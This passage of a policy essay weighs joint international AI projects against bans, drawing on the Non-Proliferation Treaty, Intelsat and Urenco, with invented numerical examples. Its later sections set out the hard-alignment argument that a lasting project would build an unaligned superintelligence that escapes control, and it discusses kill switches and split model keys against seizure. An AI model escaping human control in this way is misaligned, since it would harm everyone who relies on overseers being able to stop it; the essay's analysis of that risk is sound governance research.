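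A joint project can reduce the fear of a rival only if the rival is in it. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best laboratory. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founding member, because it presumes that the United States would not agree to that. China would then face a well-funded American-led coalition building superintelligence and have little say over what the coalition did. That might frighten China more than the present race among companies.

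A rival state that joined the project would still need to see what the project was doing. Barnard and colleagues thought security would be firmest in a world with no secrets about atomic energy. MAGIC would instead separate its scientists into compartments and vet research before sharing it, even with member states, because the results might help someone build dangerous AI elsewhere. That is sensible, but a government that can see only part of the laboratory may still wonder what the rest is doing.

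### How much members would need to receive

The invented example of a state that first prefers to leave a ban in year 12 can also show what a joint project would add. The state's gain from leaving starts at 1 per cent of national income and grows by 15 per cent a year, while its expected loss from leaving is 5 per cent.

Suppose that the project gives the state a share *s* of that gain and takes it away if the state leaves. Suppose also that the project itself carries a share *q* of the risk of an open race, and that the state expects its departure to start such a race. Leaving then looks better once

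(1 − *s*) × 1% × 1.15ᵗ > (1 − *q*) × 5%

where *t* is the number of years since the agreement began.

| Share of the gain that members receive | Year in which leaving first looks better, if the project is safe | The same, if the project carries half the risk of a race |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 17 | 12 |
| 80 per cent | 24 | 19 |
| 90 per cent | 28 | 24 |

A perfectly safe project that delivered half the benefits would hold this state for only five years longer than a ban, because the half of the benefits it doesn't deliver keeps growing. If the project also carried half the risk, it would last exactly as long as the ban. In this model, a joint project outlasts a ban only if *s* is greater than *q*, meaning that members get a larger share of the benefits than of the risk.

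Someone who holds the hard-alignment view will object that no project could meet this condition for long, since the systems with the greatest benefits would also be uncontrollable. Supporters of MAGIC can reply that the project would stop before building such a system. But then it might have little to offer. Its first products would be specialised medical and scientific AI, which the draft ban already allows, so they would hardly count towards *s*. If MAGIC then spent ten years waiting for a proof of safety, its members would be under something very like a ban.

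### What a leaver would lose

A benefit keeps a state in a joint project only if the other members can take it away. Forethought's draft treaty is fairly well designed for this. A member receives profits in proportion to its investment, a say in decisions, and the right to buy advanced chips. A country outside the project can still get some profits, access to approved models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, if it has not trained a forbidden model or attacked a member. A country that breaks these conditions loses all these benefits, along with all trade in AI and its products.

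If a state left MAGIC, the other members could stop its dividends and model access within a day, but it would keep every discovery it had already received, and its scientists would remember what they had learned. Withholding later discoveries might also be hard to justify, especially if one was a cancer treatment and the patients had no part in their government's decision. The low cost of sharing, which Hausenloy and colleagues count as an advantage, would also make such discoveries easy to copy. Members also could not withhold the safety that comes from everyone else's restraint. A project that wanted to keep its members would therefore do better to sell them continuing services than to hand over its methods.

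These penalties would matter most to countries that could not build advanced AI themselves. New Zealand would lose a great deal by leaving and could not replace what it lost. The United States or China could lose access for a year or two and then have systems of its own. Finke expects that under a plain compute cap, without shared control over one another's hardware, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, because breaking the cap would bring them only minor material losses. A joint project would give states more to lose by leaving, but it would add the least for those whose departure would do the most damage.

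### Why the leading state would share

The leading state has to give up the most at the beginning. The 1946 consultants argued that the American nuclear monopoly would end anyway, probably within five to twenty years, so the United States would only be giving up a temporary advantage. This argument looks even stronger for AI, since Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. But a government that expected superintelligence within those seven months might think the lead was worth more than any agreement.

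Forethought suggests more practical reasons for the United States to work with partners. They would share the cost and supply talented researchers, some of whom might refuse to work for a purely American project. The Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain could guarantee equipment to the project, or threaten to sell it to China if the United States went ahead alone. Forethought says these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently once they believe AGI is near.

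The voting rules would also leave the United States with most of the power. It would hold 52 per cent of the equity and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five of the other eight founders to agree to a major decision, and those eight could not pass one without it.

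The United States could let its partners help pay for AGI and then seize it, because half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. To prevent this, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member a switch that can shut the data centres down, and splitting the encrypted model among the founders so that nobody can use it unless two-thirds of them agree. It concedes that splitting the model this way may not be technically feasible. A host government with engineers and enough time could also probably disconnect the switches. To guard against seizure, the 1946 plan relied on the other countries having similar plants of their own to seize, but that would offer little protection if the first state to take control of a superintelligence could stop the rest from catching up.

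Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, is one encouraging precedent for a leader choosing to share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States could have built the system alone, and its allies put no serious pressure on it to share. It set up Intelsat with them in 1964 because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes in return for a promise to renegotiate later. Intelsat's satellites served every inhabited continent by 1969, and the organisation kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than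 a decade.

But the monopoly didn't last. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and created a procedure for members to set up separate systems. Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. As members found the same service elsewhere, they had less to lose by doing without Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American reason for supporting it. The members privatised it in 2001. Competition did no harm in that case, because Intelsat wasn't set up to stop others from having satellites.

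## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a ban with a permitted outlet

The Atomic Development Authority was never created, but in 1968, 22 years after it was proposed, states agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a looser arrangement that also combined a ban with a permitted outlet. The treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons, leaves them free to build reactors, and promises them help with the technology. It has been in force for 56 years, and among members of the United Nations only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The treaty is closer to licensed development than to a joint project, because each member runs its own reactors under international inspection, a combination that the consultants of 1946 had expected to fail.

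### The bargain

Under the treaty, a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may not hand their weapons to anyone else, but the treaty sets no date for giving them up. Every other member joins without nuclear weapons and must not acquire them.

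| Article | What members promise |
|---|---|
| II | Members without nuclear weapons will not make or acquire them |
| III | Those members will accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and nobody will export such material to them without it |
| IV | All members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it will do so |
| VI | All members, which in practice means the five, will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |

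The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses inspections and accounting, called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors weigh, sample, seal and film it. They compare what enters each plant with what leaves. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the uranium isotope used in bombs, either of which is roughly enough for one weapon.

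This accounting has the same weakness as adding up chip-hours in a data centre. A large plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if no one has cheated. But a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1970, whereas the compute needed for a given AI model falls every year. Uranium enrichment, unlike plutonium, has become easier. A centrifuge plant uses about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older kind of plant, so a government can hide it much more easily. That change took decades to spread. If AI methods improve threefold a year, they produce a fiftyfold gain in less than four years.

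No international body had ever had this much control over what countries did at home. Finke thinks states accepted it because their leaders were so afraid of nuclear war. President John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

### The first term and the extension of 1995

The American and Soviet drafters wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy, West Germany and some other industrial countries did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while others kept them. The compromise was a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately.

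When the treaty's members met in New York in April 1995, more than 100 of them, already a majority, publicly supported extending it indefinitely. Indonesia and about a dozen others preferred renewable 25-year terms, because the five weapon states would then have to earn each renewal. They would have lost a vote and resented the result. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, instead negotiated a package that everyone could accept without voting. In return for the indefinite extension, the members without nuclear weapons got a tougher review every five years, a list of disarmament aims that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab governments had insisted on the resolution because of Israel's arsenal.

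Governments opened a test ban for signature in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist. The extension removed the danger that the treaty would expire, but members without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let it run out, which left them with few ways to enforce the promises they received.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had been a member since the treaty came into force. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and reported no problems. They were checking only the material Iraq had declared, in the buildings it had listed. In 1991, the ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that thousands of people had been working secretly on ways to make a bomb, some of them elsewhere on the same site. One method used giant electromagnets to enrich uranium. American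 engineers had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and Western governments had not expected anyone to revive it.

The agency's board responded by confirming that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. States that sign it must report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal enrichment from years before. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not.

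The NPT's members strengthened their inspections in the same decade that the BWC's members failed to create any. The NPT's members already had an inspectorate with staff, laboratories and a board that could act on a scandal. They also didn't need everyone's consent, because each state signed its protocol separately with the agency. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, although the states with the most to hide might be the last to sign.

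### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992, when inspectors soon concluded that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. According to Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, just before it took effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years. American officials then confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, and it completed its withdrawal in January 2003. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and has since developed missiles with intercontinental range. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but that has made no practical difference.

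Other states had plenty of warning. North Korea first announced its withdrawal thirteen years before its first nuclear test, and actually withdrew nearly four years before it. But a long warning helps only if states are willing to act on it, and they failed to stop North Korea because none of them wanted to risk a war on the Korean peninsula, with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery.

A breach may also encourage others. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of nuclear nonproliferation rules and found strong support for the idea that an institution's track record affects later compliance. If that is right, failures will tend to cluster, and assuming a constant yearly failure rate will understate the risk to a treaty after its first serious breach.

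Iran has been a member since 1970. An exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually strict inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually went beyond the limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

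A second war broke out on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. It has also never let them into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring under threat of attack but is firmly committed to resuming its obligations when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

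Iran has not left the treaty. Some of its lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In late November, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass such a law once the country's leaders decided to leave, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported. For now, Iran may gain more by staying in, because it defends its enrichment as a right under Article IV and announcing an exit could bring another attack.

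The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on military strikes as a last resort, but Iran's case suggests that strikes could make compliance harder to verify. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the plants that inspectors knew about and also ended the inspections there. A country whose data centres had just been bombed would have little reason to let inspectors back in, and its rivals would have to guess what it was doing with the chips that survived.

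### The 2026 review conference

Diplomats from 130 states reviewed the treaty in New York for four weeks in the spring of 2026 and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus. The biggest obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said privately that the United States had insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites.

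The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, one of the unkept promises of 1995. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five weapon states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. In late November the members were still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

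Viet called the third failure disastrous. That is probably too strong, since earlier conferences also failed, in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and none of these failures changed any member's obligations. The draft was also modest. It would have reaffirmed the treaty and decisions from earlier conferences, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026). Kimball also found that members still voice strong support for the treaty but do little to act on it. As with the BWC, the treaty's text seems safe, but its members have become less able to improve it.

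### Whether the treaty made the difference

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the five weapon states, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined too.

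Comparing the outcome with Kennedy's forecast overstates the treaty's success. Kennedy had reason to sound alarmed because he was arguing for a test ban, and forecasters at the time tended to assume that countries able to build a bomb would want one. Sweden worked towards a bomb for years but dropped the idea at about the time the treaty opened for signature, partly because its generals preferred to spend the money on conventional forces.

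A stricter test is to count the countries that built their first bomb after the treaty came into force in 1970. There were four: India (which tested in 1974), South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Only North Korea had joined the treaty before building a bomb. Israel is not counted because it had probably built its first by 1970.

| What counts as a failure | Failures in 56 years | Yearly rate | Chance of 30 years without one |
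|---|---|---|---|
| A member builds a bomb | 1 | 1.8% | 58% |
| Any new country builds a bomb | 4 | 7% | 11% |

These rates rest on very few events and could easily be several times too high or too low. The second row is more relevant to AI, because a superintelligence built outside a treaty would be as dangerous as one built inside it. Neither row is close to the one-third of 1 per cent that a dependable thirty-year halt would need.

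A count of bombs also doesn't show whether the treaty changed what its members did. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea makes that claim harder to defend, because it secretly separated plutonium while it was a member. The statistical evidence for a broader effect is mixed. Of 13 studies that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

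The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing, gets help with nuclear technology and avoids suspicion. If most members were like that, members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. A second kind of country wants a bomb but signs under pressure and finds that inspections make the work too risky. In a third kind, a new government regrets what its predecessor signed but can't expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third kinds, but all three look the same in the data, and all of them say they never wanted the bomb.

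Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They treated each country in each year as one observation and used a statistical model to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired observations of members and non-members that had very similar estimates. The yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, nearly a sixfold difference. The lower figure is plausible, because it would mean that about two of the 185 or so members without weapons were pursuing a bomb in a typical year, and Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran all did so at some point in the 1980s and 1990s.

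Matching can correct only for what researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb tries to hide it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle. Nobody can rerun history without the treaty or assign membership at random. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller one could still reduce a sixfold effect to a twofold one. The treaty probably makes members less likely to seek a bomb, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

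### Threats, bribes and protection

Two popular accounts describe the treaty as a bargain that most countries accept willingly or as a cartel of the strong. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that each is half right. In their model, nonproliferation becomes widespread only if the superpowers work together to coerce the countries that would otherwise build a bomb. But the superpowers have the means to coerce only a few, so most countries have to comply voluntarily. In this account, Washington and Moscow learned to cooperate after seeing what the French and Chinese bombs did to their own alliances. The historian Leopoldo Nuti replied in an ISSF roundtable that Coe and Vaynman had paid too little attention to Soviet fear of a West German bomb and to the arms balance that made each superpower vulnerable to the other.

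Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models the spread of nuclear weapons as many local rivalries in which each side arms because it expects the other to. In the model, the superpowers can restrain these rivals with threats and bribes, and private deals with single countries support the general treaty instead of undermining it.

The history of the countries that seriously tried to get a nuclear bomb fits these accounts well. Each country below either was a treaty member when it tried or joined as it gave up.

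| Country | What stopped or interrupted the attempt |
|---|---|
| South Korea | American pressure in the mid-1970s; it ratified the treaty in 1975 |
| Taiwan | American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988 |
| Iraq | Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed |
| Libya | Sanctions, the seizure of a cargo of centrifuge parts, and a deal with the United States and Britain in 2003 |
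| North Korea | Fuel oil and promised reactors, from 1994 to 2002; nothing since |
| Iran | Relief from sanctions under the 2015 deal; Israeli and American bombing since 2025 |

South Korea and Taiwan gave way to the United States because they relied on it for protection. That protection may have restrained more countries than the treaty's inspectors did. West Germany and Japan could both have built a bomb, but American guarantees gave them much less reason to want one. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that countries in general stay in the treaty because they feel safe under American power, and that they will start wanting bombs if the Trump administration destroys the order that power supports. Polls in South Korea regularly find that about 70 per cent of people want a national bomb. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower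 Nuclear Cooperation* adds that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation on which nonproliferation has depended.

If these accounts are right, the NPT could last for decades and then weaken quickly, for reasons unrelated to its rules. An AI agreement led by Washington and Beijing would face the same danger from the start.

### What access to reactors was worth

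The offer of peaceful technology appears only once in the table, in the North Korean freeze. That freeze lasted eight years, but the promised reactors were never finished, and North Korea started enriching uranium during it. The table is biased against the offer, though, because it omits countries that never tried for a bomb, including any that the offer satisfied.

There are other reasons to doubt that the help itself kept members in. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, so most members stay in the treaty without generating any nuclear power. The IAEA spends roughly €100 million a year on technical help for about 150 countries, much of it in medicine and farming. This is useful, but averages less than €1 million per country. Countries outside the treaty got help too, including reactors for India, Israel and Pakistan. The main exporting countries agreed in 1992 to require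 inspection of a buyer's whole nuclear industry, which made membership more valuable, but in 2008 they made an exception for India. Because a country could often get the technology without joining, the threat of losing it was weak.

Permission to keep a nuclear industry probably mattered much more than help in building one. West Germany and Japan had ambitious civilian programmes in the 1960s and worried that inspectors would pass their industrial secrets to competitors. They would have been very unlikely to sign a treaty that closed their reactors, and a ban would then have left out the countries most able to build a bomb quickly. The permission also made inspection easier to accept, since a country that buys foreign fuel and equipment expects the seller to ask how they will be used.

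Access to peaceful technology therefore explains a good deal of why so many countries joined, but the few that wanted a bomb gave up mainly because of pressure and protection. A treaty that banned all nuclear technology would surely have had far fewer members and ended much sooner. Even with peaceful technology allowed, the treaty would probably have lost several members without American power behind it.

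### Where the parallel with AI fails

The NPT was much easier for its members to accept than an AI ban would be. Countries can generate nuclear power without building bombs, so the treaty could give its members almost all the economic value of nuclear technology and forbid only the weapon. In the invented example's terms, *s*, the share of the gain that members received, was close to 1. An AI project might never get near that figure, because the most useful systems may also be the ones its members fear.

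The gain from leaving the NPT didn't grow much either. The consultants of 1946 expected atomic energy to become a major source of power, but it now supplies only about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and members can have it anyway. They give up the bomb, which is worth about as much to a frightened country today as it was in 1970. The benefits that countries forgo under an AI ban, by contrast, could rise every year.

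The NPT also let the strongest states keep the nuclear weapons it denied to everyone else, so it would have failed from the start if its aim had been a world without them. Most members have tolerated this inequality for half a century, with growing complaints about Article VI. They have done so partly because nuclear weapons are good for deterring an attack but not for much else. France, for example, could not use its bombs to run Brazil. But a few states with an obedient superintelligence might be able to dominate the rest, so the excluded countries would have far more reason to resist a joint project that reserved the superintelligence for its founders.

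On the hard-alignment view, an exception for five states would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, because the agreement would have to restrain the United States and China themselves. When South Korea and Taiwan wanted a bomb, a stronger country they depended on could make them stop. Neither the United States nor China depends on anyone in that way, and each could pressure the other only by accepting serious harm to itself.

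## How shared development can lead to the forbidden capability

A member of the NPT can run a reactor for forty years without building a bomb, but throughout that time it trains engineers and produces plutonium. Critics of a permitted joint AI project expect a worse problem, because its scientists would work on the same technology that the agreement denies to everyone else. There were two famous leaks from peaceful nuclear programmes, and researchers have long used statistics to argue about how typical they are.

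### India's reactor and Urenco's centrifuges

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but nobody inspected the reactor. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from that reactor. The Indian government called it a peaceful explosion and said it had kept its promise. That claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had spent years studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges. Canada cut off its nuclear help, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

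Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working in Amsterdam for a contractor to Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. Within months of the Indian test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered to help build a bomb. He went home in December 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuges and of the firms that made their parts, and later ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), Pakistan passed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002 with Khan's help.

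Urenco is the closer precedent for a joint AI project, because several governments jointly owned it and used it to share a dangerous technology. It was very effective at restraining its members. Neither West Germany nor the Netherlands built a bomb, and the company is still in business. But its technology leaked through one employee of a subcontractor, and the countries that benefited were all outside the arrangement.

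### How often peaceful help leads to a bomb

People remember these two cases because they went wrong, so they don't show whether peaceful nuclear help generally spreads weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined this question using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a power reactor seemed to raise the risk.

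Kroenig studied a narrower category called sensitive assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help with building a plant that could make such material. Twelve countries received it between 1958 and 1997. Other things being equal, a recipient's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons was about eight times that of a country without such help. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients' risk was a little over four times that of non-recipients. These estimates are based on very few events. Nine countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The result held when Kroenig removed any one of the three.

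Help from the IAEA, the kind of help Article IV of the NPT encourages, shows a similar pattern. Between 1972 and 2000, countries with more IAEA projects on finding uranium, making fuel or running reactors were more likely to have a weapons programme. The estimated chance of a weapons programme was 0.14 per cent for a country with 0.7 such projects under way, the average, and 0.75 per cent for a country with 4.1. Weapons-seekers did not favour medical and farming projects. A former inspector said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help.

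The main challenge to this research is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller compared countries that had a nuclear energy programme, meaning they were running or building a nuclear power station, with countries that did not.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
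| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Yearly chance that a country seeking a bomb faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The percentages in the top row represent only four starts in countries with an energy programme and eleven in countries without, so their apparent support for Fuhrmann is weak. Countries with power stations are also richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. After adjusting for this, Miller found that an energy programme multiplied the odds of seeking a bomb by about 1.4, and the margin of error easily included no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In 28 countries, an energy programme never led to a serious attempt at a bomb.

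Miller explains this with the last two rows of the table. A country with a nuclear energy programme buys equipment abroad and admits inspectors, which makes a weapons programme hard to hide. It also depends on imported fuel, which suppliers can cut off. In 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials discussing American demands thought Taiwan had to accept them, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned its energy programme partly as a route to a bomb, but it then chose reactors that ran on American enriched uranium because they were cheaper, and this choice hindered its pursuit of a bomb.

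The intelligence figures are weaker evidence than they look, since they come only from assessments that the American government chose to declassify. The restraints also failed to stop South Africa, which used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant, made bomb material there, and largely misled American intelligence. They depend on the United States having something to withhold, and a Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry is weakening them.

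### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Fuhrmann counts nuclear power agreements with more than 20 countries that never began building a power station, whereas Miller counts only countries that did. Miller also leaves out research reactors, the kind India used for its bomb. Kroenig leaves out all reactors, so India is not among his twelve recipients. His list includes Pakistan because of the help it got from France and China, and doesn't mention what Khan took from the Netherlands.

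Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with uranium, so the help can seem to have caused the ambition. Sometimes the supplier wants the bomb to spread, as France apparently did when it gave Israel a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design. The IAEA projects offer some evidence on timing, because countries tended to have more of them up to three years before starting a weapons programme. But a government may have wanted a bomb for more than three years before its programme's earliest datable start.

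The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Help with making fuel or bomb material appears to bring a country much closer to a weapon, but owning a power station that runs on imported fuel does not appear to. Some American politicians have drawn the same distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* describes proposals to make buyers of American nuclear technology give up enrichment and reprocessing.

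An AI project could follow that rule by selling its members the use of its models while keeping the models and training methods to itself. Members would then be in Taiwan's position, with electricity but no fuel plant. But someone still has to run the fuel plant, and in the nuclear case it was usually a country that already had the bomb or was protected by one that did. In a joint AI project, the members own the laboratory themselves, and no outside supplier has an interest in stopping them.

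### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a way to judge how hard such a line is to police. They define distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian drones. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by the technology's physical appearance, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other.

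AI does badly on nearly all of these if the line is drawn between permitted AI and superintelligence rather than between civilian and military uses. The same chips in the same building can train either. Engineers would use much the same methods for both, and might not know during training which they would get. An operator could serve a model to the public by day and use it for forbidden research at night. Turning a permitted model into a forbidden one might take a few weeks of further training. Size is the one good physical clue, and it becomes less useful each year as methods improve.

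Vaynman and Volpe also consider how widely a technology is used, since inspectors looking for one thing may see much else. They class nuclear technology as hard to distinguish but narrow in its uses, which helps explain why states could accept intrusive inspections. AI is already used in banks, hospitals, armies and most large companies. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, and states failed to reach agreements on almost all of those that were both hard to distinguish and widely used. They call this combination a "dead zone", but add that technology alone does not decide whether states cooperate.

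A joint project avoids part of this problem because its members would be watching a laboratory they all own, so they would expose fewer national secrets than under licensed development. But even members who could see everything in the laboratory would still need to know which training run to stop.

### When the danger is the intended product

A reactor leads to a bomb only if somebody decides to build one. India exploded a bomb 14 years after its reactor started up, and at any point in those years the government could have kept the plutonium out of a weapon. An AI project that exists to build stronger AI needs no such decision to reach superintelligence, because if all goes to plan, each model is more capable than the last and one of them is a superintelligence.

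People who hold the hard-alignment view build their objection to a joint project on this:

1. A joint project that lasts, and does its job, will eventually be able to build a superintelligence.
2. No method available by then will reliably align it.
3. A superintelligence that nobody has aligned would probably cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
4. The project will not stop in time, because its staff cannot tell which model will be the fatal one or because its members will not let them stop.
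5. So the longer the project lasts, the more likely it is to end in catastrophe.

On this view, loyalty among the members makes matters worse, because the benefits that give them a stake in the project also give them a reason to train the next model. A project that fell apart after three years would leave behind an open race and a large stock of chips, but one that held together for thirty years would still reach the forbidden capability through orderly, joint development.

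The argument is valid whoever owns the laboratory. Barnett and Scher, who regard loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon, apply much the same reasoning to a project run by the United States alone. They rate the risk of losing control as high for such a project and low for a halt. Adding governments would reduce the pressure to race, but the project would still need a way to align the system it built.

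The argument's first premise is true of Forethought's plan, which sets out to build superintelligence, but would be false of MAGIC if MAGIC actually stopped and waited when its safety work failed. Nobody knows whether the second premise is true. Anthropic has written that safe development could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, in a passage quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a set of proposals for a project under the US government.

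An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that second premise. Suppose the project's next generation of models has a 3 per cent chance of getting out of control. With each later generation, this risk could stay the same, fall by a fifth as researchers learn more, or rise by a fifth because stronger systems are harder to control.

| Risk from one generation to the next | Chance of catastrophe within 5 generations | Within 10 | Within 20 |
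|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Stays at 3 per cent | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| Rises by a fifth | 20% | 56% | More than 99% |

If the risk of catastrophe falls over time, a project that gets through its early years is fairly safe for good, and its members should want it to last. If the risk rises, continuing the project eventually kills them. It would be hard to tell early on whether the risk was falling, constant or rising, because in all three cases the project would most likely get through its first five generations without a catastrophe.

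### Whether the project could stop short

Supporters of a joint project mostly dispute the fourth premise, that the project won't stop in time. They would cap what it may build, make it scale up slowly, or confine it to narrow systems and safety research.

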